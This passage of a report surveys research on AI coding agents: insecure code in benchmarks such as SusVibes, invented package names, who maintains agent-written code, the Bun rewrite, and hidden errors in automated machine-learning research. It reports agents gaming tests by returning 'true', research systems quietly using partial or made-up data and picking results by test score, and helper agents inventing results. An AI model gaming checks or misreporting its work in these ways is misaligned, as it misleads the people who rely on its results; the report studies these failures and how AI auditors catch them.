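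One participant couldn't remember whether an encryption key had to be a prime number and said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Another got message-signing code with a missing import statement, added the import, wrote tests and submitted the answer when they passed. The answer was functionally correct but insecure. Like the developers in the acceptance studies, this participant checked only whether the code worked.

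Many developers know about the problem in general. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports a survey by Snyk, a firm that sells security software, in which 56.4% said that AI assistants commonly make insecure suggestions. This is compatible with Perry's result, because a developer can know that one suggestion in four is insecure without knowing which one.

### Agents on tasks where people had failed

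Perry's participants wrote short answers from scratch, but an agent usually adds code to an existing project. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes to test this. They began with open-source Python projects in which somebody had found and fixed a vulnerability, and constructed each task in four steps:

1. Go back to the version just before the fix.
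2. Remove the vulnerable feature.
3. Have a language model write a request that describes what the feature should do, without mentioning the vulnerability.
4. Ask an agent to build the feature, then run the project's functional tests and the tests that came with the security fix.

The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness, in projects that average about 1,200 files. BaxBench, an older benchmark, also combines functional tests with attacks designed by experts, but it covers only 13 types of weakness and focuses on the server side of web applications.

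Claude 4 Sonnet with the agent framework SWE-agent produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest rate of any combination. Of those 106 working solutions, 22 were also secure, which is 11.8% of all tasks.

One of the failures was in password checking in Django, a widely used web framework. When somebody tries to log in to an account that has no usable password, the correct code runs a dummy password check so that every failed login takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker who measures response times could find out which usernames exist. No functional test would fail, because the function still returns the right answer.

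Newer agents do considerably better. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, runs SusVibes on new models as they appear. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) report the company's results for September 2026. Earlier scores are in *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (Endor Labs, 2026).

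| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (tested February 2026) | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
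| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (September) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

A model's ability to write working code is a poor predictor of how secure the code is. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had the same functional score in the same tool, but GPT-5.5 produced secure solutions about twice as often. The best security score rose from 24.0% to 37.4% between April and September, although Compagna calls progress on security slow.

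The data can't support Haynes's suggestion that the two September models have nearly the same share of secure solutions because the problem itself is difficult. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure, a share with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and the older Opus 5 had already reached 44%. With a margin of error that large, the ranking of the top three models could also easily be due to chance.

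### Can the scores be trusted?

Endor Labs benefits commercially when agents look unsafe, and it has revised its scores by several points. In April, Haynes (2026) announced in *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* that the model was the first to exceed 20% on security, but the company's later table gives it at most 18.4%. GPT-5.4's score rose from 17.3% in Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026) to 21.8%.

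The scores are uncertain partly because the original fixes are public. A model may have seen them in training, and an agent may find them in the project's history or on the web. Endor Labs looks for signs of this, has a language model judge the suspicious cases, and counts confirmed ones as failures. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives the scores before and after this correction. Fable 5.1 falls from 41.3% to 37.4% and Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4%, which reverses their order. The corrected scores may be too low, since a model that remembered a fix might have been able to work it out without remembering it. The uncorrected scores are a poor guide to performance on private code, whose fixes no model has seen.

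The security tests can also be too strict, because each was written for one particular fix and may reject others that are equally safe. Zhao and colleagues checked all the tests by hand and rewrote those with this problem. Endor Labs uses a 200-task version and excludes the tasks it considers unfair, about 21 by its figures.

### What would a person have scored?

SusVibes contains only features that a human developer had once built insecurely, so a secure share of 43% does not mean that 57% of the working code agents write every day is vulnerable. The original human code would, by construction, score 100% on function and 0% on security.

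That doesn't show that agents are safer than people either. If a teacher makes an exam only from questions that one student got wrong, any classmate who answers a few correctly will outscore that student, even if that student is the best in the class. A fair comparison would require giving the same requests to other developers who don't know the projects and counting how often they make the original mistake.

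Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *SecureVibeBench* that earlier benchmarks can't fairly compare people with agents because they don't reproduce the situations in which human developers introduced vulnerabilities. They reconstructed 105 such situations from 41 C and C++ projects. Somewhat more than half of the leading models' working solutions repeat the human vulnerability or contain an equivalent mistake. The benchmark makes the conditions more alike and shows whether agents repeat human vulnerabilities, but tasks that start from known human failures still leave out everything people got right.

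Models score higher on simpler tests. In 2025, Veracode, which also sells security testing, gave more than 100 models a set of 80 tasks, and GPT-5 Mini wrote secure code for 72% of them, according to *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025). That figure isn't comparable with the SusVibes scores because the tasks and pass criteria differ. Watson also reports that other major providers had made little or no progress, but Endor Labs' 2026 results for Anthropic's models suggest that this is no longer true.

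### Flaws in published projects

Benchmarks can't show how many flaws reach real projects, but the AI-labelled commits that Liu and colleagues examined provide some evidence. Their scanner found 22,687 new security issues, concentrated in 1.7% of the commits but spread over a quarter of the projects. The most common type, at 38%, was code that builds a file path in a way that might let an attacker reach other files.

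Most of these are risky patterns rather than proven vulnerabilities. In one project, Copilot wrote a command in a form that would let an attacker run other commands if outside input reached it. The command was fixed text, so nobody could exploit it at the time. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed the pattern.

In a more serious case, Copilot added a function to Microsoft's Data Formulator that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, much as the ticket company's search did with surnames. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before a maintainer rewrote it.

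These counts have no human baseline, and Mao's comparison of AI-written and human-written files gave opposite results for two closely related languages. So neither study settles whether AI-written code in published projects is less secure than human-written code.

### Invented package names

Models also make a security mistake that has no close equivalent in hand-written code. Most programs use packages, ready-made components that developers install by name from a public registry. Models sometimes invent a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that the security researcher Bar Lanyado found that if somebody registers such a name, developers install the package. An attacker could distribute malicious code by registering one.

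Suppose the ticket company's agent calls for a package named "group-refunds". The installation fails if nobody has registered that name, which alerts the developer to the problem. But if an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds and she sees no error. The attacker only has to find a name that models repeatedly make up, which he can do by asking them common programming questions.

People mistype package names too, and attackers have long registered likely misspellings. But a developer can recognise a misspelling of a package she knows, whereas an invented name looks like one of the many real packages she has never heard of. Checking the package's age, author and number of users before installing it would catch many cases. If an agent installs packages by itself, there may be nobody to make that check.

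### Do instructions help?

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to write secure code. The agents in all the SusVibes results above had already received a general instruction to do this. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger versions with Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list and then wrote the code with them in mind. In the other, the researchers told the agent which type of weakness the task involved.

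| Instruction | Working solutions (of 186) | Of these, secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 |
| Agent chooses the likely weaknesses | 93 | 27 |
| Researchers name the weakness | 103 | 28 |

The share of working code that was secure rose from 21% to between 27% and 29%, but the agent also broke more features. Some solutions that had been secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. A gain of five or six tasks could be partly due to chance.

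When asked to identify the weaknesses itself, the agent named about seven per task, although most tasks had only one, and it still missed roughly 40% of the real ones. Even when the researchers named the weakness, nearly three-quarters of the working solutions were insecure, so failing to recognise the risk is only part of the problem. The agent used a 2025 model, and newer ones may make better use of being told the weakness.

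The software an agent builds on may affect security more than the wording of the prompt does. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application without specifying how to secure it, then ran 33 attacks on the results. The scores mostly reflected the framework the application was built on. This is plausible, since a framework that always sends commands and user input to the database separately gives an agent little opportunity to introduce an SQL injection vulnerability. The test was small, though, with 12 sessions and two starting projects.

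### What scanners and AI review can find

Scanners are good at finding familiar patterns. The scanner Liu and colleagues used flagged the unsafe query in Data Formulator, and it would probably flag the ticket company's query too. But Sandoval and colleagues decided against using scanners to count flaws, because the tools raised too many false alarms and missed too many real problems. Instead, three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading the students' code together.

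Some flaws have no suspicious pattern. One SusVibes task concerns the compiler for the Vyper programming language. The vulnerable version recorded the new length of a list before copying the list's contents, which let a program read and write outside the list. The fix reversed the two steps. Each line is harmless by itself, and Haynes notes that all the functional tests pass with either order.

Fable 5.1 got the order right. According to Compagna, it spent about 90 steps reading the compiler before it wrote anything. In another task, it rebuilt a function that removes dangerous content from web pages, avoiding the original flaw and adding a protection that the human fix lacked. Agents can therefore reason about security in unfamiliar code, but not reliably enough for anyone to skip checking their code. Reviewers would have to examine all 156 of Fable 5.1's working solutions to find the 67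 that are secure, which adds to a review load that people already struggle with.

AI can do some of that examining. Ong and Vikati mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old code that people had written and maintained, so models can find flaws that many human reviewers missed. Searching finished code for vulnerabilities is a different task from avoiding them while building a feature, so a model that writes insecure code may still be able to find the flaws afterward. Running such a search on Fable 5.1's 89 insecure and 67 secure solutions would show how many of the insecure ones it catches and how often it wrongly flags a secure one.

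## Can AI agents maintain code that no person understands?

AI agents can repair and rewrite large programs without anyone reading most of the code, at least where good tests expose their mistakes. Nobody has shown that they can maintain a program this way for years. In open-source projects, more than four-fifths of the later changes to ag-written code still come from people's accounts. When researchers had agents repeatedly extend programs the agents had written, the code usually got messier and failed more often.

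### The case for not reading the code

People study code so that they can change it safely. If an agent can read a program in minutes, explain it, change it and test the result, nobody has to remember how it works between changes. A new developer at the ticket company could ask an agent about refunds instead of looking for a colleague who remembers. Models also keep improving, so next year's agent may easily clean up code that this year's agent wrote badly. On this view, comprehension debt takes less work to clear every year, and a team that studies code to clear it now is wasting its time.

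On this argument, agents also make it practical to follow Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start afresh, which most companies could not afford when a rewrite took years. In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a large program for running JavaScript, into another programming language in 11 days. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two and that languages had become expendable.

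Some teams already have agents maintain code that people don't have to review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says his team at the security software company StrongDM forbids people to write or review code. He writes that long series of AI edits used to accumulate errors until the program collapsed, but began to make it more correct with a new version of Claude 3.5 in October 2024. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built without any hand-written code. People may review its pull requests, but agents do almost all the reviewing. The team accepts code that doesn't suit human taste as long as it is correct, maintainable and readable for future agents.

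### What OpenAI and StrongDM measured

Lopopolo reports that in five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced about a million lines of code. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. This shows that a small team can ship working software without typing code. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the usual time, but nobody built the product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI sells the agent that wrote the code. Lopopolo gives no figures for defects or repair times, and says the team doesn't know how the architecture will hold up over years.

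The engineers still had to understand a good deal. They designed a strict architecture in which each part of the code may depend only on certain others, and enforced it with automatic checks. They also found that the agent copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Later it wrote its standards down as rules and scheduled agents to look for violations. One rule was to prefer shared functions to new ones, which might have prevented the ticket company's second rounding rule. But the engineers presumably knew which rules to write partly because they had spent those Fridays cleaning up the code.

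McCarthy describes a method but reports no results. His team's agents cheated on ordinary tests, for example by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote scenarios that describe what a user does from start to finish, often storing them outside the codebase so that agents can't tailor the code to them. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, which lets it run thousands of scenarios an hour. A language model helps judge the runs, and the team measures success by "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

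Users can be satisfied with incorrect code. Suppose a customer returns three $19.99 tickets bought at a 15% group discount. The right refund is $50.97, but code that rounds each ticket's refund up to the next cent pays $51.00. The customer has no reason to complain. A scenario would catch the error only if whoever wrote it knew the company's rounding rule and stated the exact amount.

### Who changes agents' code after the merge?

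If agents could maintain their own code, they should do most of the later work on it. Two studies seem to disagree about whether they do. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, sampled 508 files that agents had created in 100 open-source projects and followed each for at least six months. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired a fault in an agent's merged change within 30 days. Rahman and colleagues tried to reconcile the two in their second study of code survival.

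| | What counts as later work | Number | By people | By agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | Any commit to a file an agent created | 1,543 | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A pull request that fixes what the agent's change got wrong | 263 | 27.4% | 72.6% (69.6% the same agent) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any commit that changes an agent's merged lines | 2,070 | 87.7% | 12.3% |

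Rahman and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the time limit and from counting pull requests instead of commits. When they counted all follow-up pull requests within 30 days, agents made 25.5% of those on Devin's code and 13.3% of those on the other agents' code. These shares are higher than in some of their other counts but still far below 70%. They think the rest of the gap probably comes from looking only at verified fixes, which their data could not isolate.

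Both findings can be true if agents mostly fix their own recent mistakes and people do the rest of the work, which is much larger and includes new features and cleanup. In Takerngsaksiri's data, verified fixes followed only 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests. Devin's changes to its own code came early, a median of 2.8 days after the merge. Of 20 such changes that Rahman and colleagues read, 14 were part of the original work and not really maintenance.

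Agents' changes also needed fixing more often. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests were followed by a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

None of these figures measures who understood the code. Sawada and colleagues identified agents by account name, so they had to leave out Codex, which does not appear under its own name. Their method also counts an agent's changes as human if a developer runs the agent under her own name, so people probably wrote less than 83% of the changes by hand. In Rahman's data, the human share falls from 87.7% to 83.7% if changes that list an agent as co-author are counted as the agent's.

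However, an agent that submits a fix may not have found the fault. In the ticket company's case, the accounts department noticed the refund error. If the developer had then told an agent to repair it, GitHub would have credited the agent with the whole fix.

An agent's fix can be merged without solving the problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make slow code faster. Nine of 30 merged fixes brought no significant speedup or made the code slower, and nearly half changed how the program behaved on inputs that their tests never reached. For most of the fixes, the agent's new tests also passed on the original code, so they could not show that the fix had any effect.

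### Agents that extend their own code

Version histories mix the work of people and agents. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents alone on 36 programming problems, each of which grows over three to eight rounds, for a total of 196 rounds. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files, then has to add two more languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections and finally three further languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the program in the first round has to rework it later.

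In each round, the agent sees its existing code and the new requirements but not the earlier conversation or the tests, much like a maintainer who inherits a program without access to its author. The requirements describe only how the program should behave, so the agent chooses the design and must build on it in later rounds.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the rounds. This standard is harsh because tests from earlier rounds still count, so one uncorrected mistake can make every later round fail. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of core functions in 66.8% of rounds. Across the models, that rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed, though later rounds may also have been inherently harder.

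Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline in the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has collected in a few large functions:

mass of a function = branching score × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with a branching score above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

For example, a 100-line function with a branching score of 20 has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Ten nine-line helper functions with a score of 3 each have a mass of 3 × √9 = 9 apiece, or 90 together. Erosion is then 200/290, or 69%, close to the agents' average of 68%.

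Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 34% and rose in 53% of the projects. This shows that such decline is not inevitable, but the comparison is loose because nobody had people solve the 36 problems given to the agents. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step for agents, but each agent step was a round of new requirements, while each project step was one commit, which may change a single line.

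According to Orlanski and colleagues, Deng's group saw a similar fall in performance, with pass rates dropping from 80% to 38% when agents built on their own code through 98 milestones in a benchmark called EvoClaw.

The evidence that newer models write cleaner code is mixed. Among OpenAI's models, average erosion fell from 73% with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 70% with Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7. These models are older than the best agents in the September security tests. The benchmark also did not test the more important question of whether a new model can clean up a program written by an older one.

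### Does tidy code help agents?

If agents work better in tidy code, a team that never reads its code still has a reason to keep it readable. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* reports that agents do worse when they build on agent-written code than on human-written code. This suggests that tidiness helps agents, but the two kinds of code may differ in other ways too.

Orlanski and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the question, although they designed it to test prompts. They told some agents to avoid a list of wordy and over-engineered patterns, and told others to write a plan first. The results for GPT-5.5 were:

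| Instruction | Erosion | Verbosity | Rounds with every test passed | Rounds with core tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 49% | 32% | 14.8% | 66.8% |
| Avoid the listed patterns | 21% | 21% | 9.2% | 63.3% |
| Plan first | 29% | 25% | 8.2% | 67.3% |

The code became much tidier, but the agent did not do better and may have done worse. The drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is only 11 of 196 rounds, so some of it could be chance. The instruction may also have distracted the agent from getting the program right, and any benefit of tidy code might appear only after more than eight rounds. Still, the result suggests that code that looks healthier to people won't necessarily be immediately easier for an agent to extend.

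### How agents translated Bun

The rewrite of Bun shows what agents can do under much better conditions. Bun's creator explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that it kept crashing or leaking memory. He had written it in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and they had sometimes released it too early, released it twice or failed to release it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite.

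He had 535,496 lines to translate, and proceeded in four steps:

1. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote this down as a guide, and agents drew up a list of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
2. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. Agents, up to 64 at a time, translated the rest. Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and had only to find faults.
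4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then kept working until the program passed its whole test suite.

The reviewing agents caught bugs that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code passed memory to another library and freed it while the library was still using it. The move to Rust was meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the cost of the rewrite at $165,000, based on Anthropic's public prices. It quotes Sumner's estimate that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

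The test suite made this possible. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests can check both the Zig and Rust versions. They contain about a million individual checks, and together with the old program they provided a reference for how the Rust version should behave. Nobody had to read the Rust code to find out whether behaviour covered by a test had changed.

Tests of this kind can't detect behaviour changes that nobody thought to check. They also suit translation far better than ordinary development, because a new feature has no old version to match. If the ticket company had agents translate its refund code, the new code would have to reproduce the wrong refunds to pass.

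The port is also a poor example of doing without human comprehension. Sumner worried about whether his team could maintain Bun afterwards, so he had the agents follow the old code closely and keep its architecture. Developers who knew the Zig version could then find their way around the Rust one. He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and read their output for problems. Gergely's conditions for success include a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust test suite.

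The public evidence about defects since the port is mostly that people are using it. In July, Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices, though it had not yet appeared in a regular Bun release. He repeated Sumner's verdict, "Boring is good". Wide use makes an obvious, general failure unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the port got rid of the occasional crashes and small memory leaks, as Sumner wanted. Judging that would require their rates before and after the change, preferably from somebody outside Anthropic.

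### What people would still have to understand

Teams that have stopped reading code still rely on people for some of the thinking. StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, argues that automatic checks have limits and should direct people to where their input matters most. People who don't read the code would still need to understand its requirements, tests, architecture and failures, and researchers have studied some of these more than others.

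An agent can't recover a requirement that nobody recorded. It could tell the ticket company that group refunds wait three days, but not why. Lopopolo makes the same point about OpenAI's product, where knowledge in a chat or in somebody's head effectively doesn't exist for the agent. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. But 44% said developers discuss designs with them in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed. These are reviewers' impressions and don't measure how often anyone catches a misunderstood requirement.

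Studies such as *Merged, Not Measured* have examined the tests that agents write, but apparently no study has examined whether a person who hasn't read the code can tell that its tests leave out something important. That skill matters a great deal if people rely on tests instead of reading the code.

Research covers architecture better, through the sketching task by Alakmeh and colleagues and the project map by Chou and colleagues. Both experiments were small and lasted hours, so they can't show whether a team keeps its understanding of a system up to date while agents change it every day.

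Failures are the hardest case, because someone may have to act before the cause is clear. Oertel and colleagues timed error searches only within single methods. There seems to be no comparable experiment in which an agent helps people investigate a large system that nobody has read. Somebody also has to answer for the damage. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends how we assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation is not ready for it. After a security failure, the company would have to explain code that its rules had forbidden anyone to review.

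## What does the evidence suggest about AI-written machine-learning research code?

AI agents can now write and run machine-learning experiments with little help. Nobody appears to have measured whether their code contains more hidden errors than code written by researchers, which itself has a poor record. In the few automated projects that outsiders have examined closely, the code mostly ran, and the worst problems were badly chosen data and shortcuts that the written reports didn't mention. A second AI can find some of these problems if it is given the code, but it also raises many false alarms.

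A typical experiment trains a model on some examples, measures it on others and compares the score with that of an existing method. Errors in such code are harder to notice than errors in a product because a researcher runs an experiment to find a result she doesn't already know. She can test whether a file loads correctly, but she can't test for an exact score, such as 83.1%, the way the ticket company can test for the exact refund on a discounted ticket.

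Many experiment scripts also run for a few days and then never again, so writing thorough tests for them seems like a waste. Nobody depends on them daily the way customers and accountants depend on refunds, so people have fewer chances to notice a mistake. A researcher will investigate a crash or an absurd score, but she is less likely to investigate a score slightly better than expected, because she was hoping for one.

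### A leak that reverses the result

Suppose the ticket company wants a model that recognises refund requests among customers' messages. An agent writes this code to train and test it:

```python
train, test = split(messages)
model.fit(train)
print(accuracy(model, test))
```

Customers often send the same message twice, and the random split puts copies on both sides. As a result, 30% of the test messages also appear in the training data. The model classifies 99% of these correctly because it has memorised them, and 80% of the messages it has never seen:

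reported accuracy = 0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 80% = 85.7%

The company's old model is too simple to memorise messages and gets 82% right in either case. The new model therefore looks 3.7 percentage points better, although it is 2 points worse on new messages. This kind of error is called data leakage, because information about the test examples has reached the model during training. Writing `split(remove_duplicates(messages))` in the first line fixes it. Both versions run without an error message, and neither contains anything that a static-analysis tool would flag.

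A researcher who suspects a leak can test for it by giving each distinct message a random label, so that there is nothing to learn, and retraining the model. Sound code should score about 50%. Leaking code will score about 65% (0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 50%) if the model memorises the random labels equally well. But if she assigns the random labels row by row, two copies of a message can get different labels and the check will miss the leak, so she needs some idea of what might be wrong before she can test for it.

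### How often people make this mistake

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that together found 294 papers affected by leakage. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

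Neither total is an error rate, because the list includes only fields in which somebody looked for problems and found them. Findings vary widely between reviews. One found pitfalls in 11 of 58 software engineering papers, and another in 22 of 30 computer security papers. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers checked only the papers, not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code themselves for 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of these papers, all published in leading political science journals, claimed that complex machine-learning models did better than a decades-old statistical method. All four contained leakage, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, on a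 scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

These researchers were mostly using machine learning as a tool in another field. People who develop machine-learning methods may know the pitfalls better, so political scientists' record is only a rough baseline for them.

### Shortcuts that the report leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such errors in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both plan experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. The researchers asked each system to build a model that works out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. They invented this task so that no language model could have seen it before.

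They also secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every reversed label, so a legitimate score could not be much above 80% or 70%, respectively.

In 40 runs, the researchers found no system that had trained its model on the test data. Their method could have missed a small leak, though. Several models scored close to 50%, and a leak that raised such a score to 60% would have stayed under the limit.

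In seven of the 40 runs, the systems used only part of the data or made up their own. Four of these runs, all by The AI Scientist v2, reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, which honest use of the data could not have produced. Two were by Agent Laboratory, which disclosed what it had done in neither paper. The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes failed to disclose it. In one Agent Laboratory run, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Programmers also test code on a small sample, but they have to switch back to the full data before they report a result.

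Luo and colleagues found a second problem in how the systems chose which experiment to build on or report. They gave each system five candidates, ranked by their results on the training data and on separate validation data, which researchers use to choose between versions. They then swapped the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

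Choosing the version of a method with the best test score makes results look better than they are. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and measures each on 1,000 test examples. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will typically score about 82%. An agent that reports only that version claims an improvement that doesn't exist. People can do the same, but an agent can try far more versions in the same time.

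Both systems used 2025 models, so today's agents may take these shortcuts less often. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily fix the selection problem, which arises because the step that picks the winner has access to the test scores.

### Working code and rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave newer agents research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a model that works on tables. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, rented processors for its experiments and $3,000 for model use. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

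They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done nearly all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. People intervened to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. In a survey before the results were known, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

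The reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the ideas when the first tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tested a few possible warning signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the conclusion would have been unjustified even if the code were correct.

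Kirgis's team also read all the code the agents had committed and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught each problem before the final draft. In the project on tables, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

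This is good evidence against large-scale misreporting in these two projects. It is weaker evidence that the code was free of accidental errors, because the team doesn't describe a systematic search for them. If an agent's data split leaked, the 85.7% it reported could be inflated without any deliberate misreporting. The code was also scattered across many folders, which would have slowed a search. Kirgis and colleagues note that such disorganization is common in academic research too.

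When the team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made most of the same misjudgements, although it found a dataset with real changes in it. Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers had also answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team acknowledges that it includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team has published the reviews so that others can judge.

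### What a checker has to see

Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of problem in automated research. For each kind, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Problem | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
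| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of a metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did no better than a coin toss. This matches what Kapoor and Narayanan found about the civil-war papers.

Even at 80%, the model raises many false alarms. Given the logs and code, it flagged 83% of the projects with leakage, but also 22% of those without it. At these rates, if 10 of 100 real projects had a leak, it would flag about 8 of them along with 20 that had none. The researchers also inserted the leaks by hand and edited the logs to match, so accidental leaks may be harder to find.

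Experiments with human checkers are rare. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes one in which eight machine-learning researchers looked for errors that the experimenters had deliberately added to an agent-written paper. Four worked without AI tools, and four could question an AI auditor. Groups of four can reveal only a very large difference. Because the experimenters had put the errors in the paper itself, participants could find them by comparing its claims with the underlying work. Data leakage is harder to find this way because the paper and the work agree.

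Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested this difference with 74 faulty results. In 49 cases, the report, the results file and the log of the run did not match, and a simple program that traced each number to its source caught them all. In the other 25, the same wrong result appeared in all three places, and the program caught none. An AI auditor flagged 23 of these, and its objection was sound in 21. The tracing program would also miss the ticket company's leak, because the code did print 85.7%. But Dong had made up the 25 wrong results, and a made-up result may be easier to spot than one that a leak produced.

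Dong's auditor did less well on scientific code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for SciCode, a benchmark of research problems with numerical tests written by scientists, and a GPT-5.6 model read each program eight times. It flagged 73% of the defective programs in at least one reading, but also 36% of the correct ones. When the task description began with the whole research problem, rather than covering only the step the program had to carry out, the model flagged 88% of the same defective programs and 69% of the correct ones. The share of errors an AI auditor finds therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. SciCode's tests contain mistakes, so some of the "defective" programs may be correct.

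When Claude Haiku 4.5 audited its own programs, it flagged about 26% of the defective ones and 18% of the correct ones. It may have been unable to recognize its own mistakes, or it may be the weaker model.

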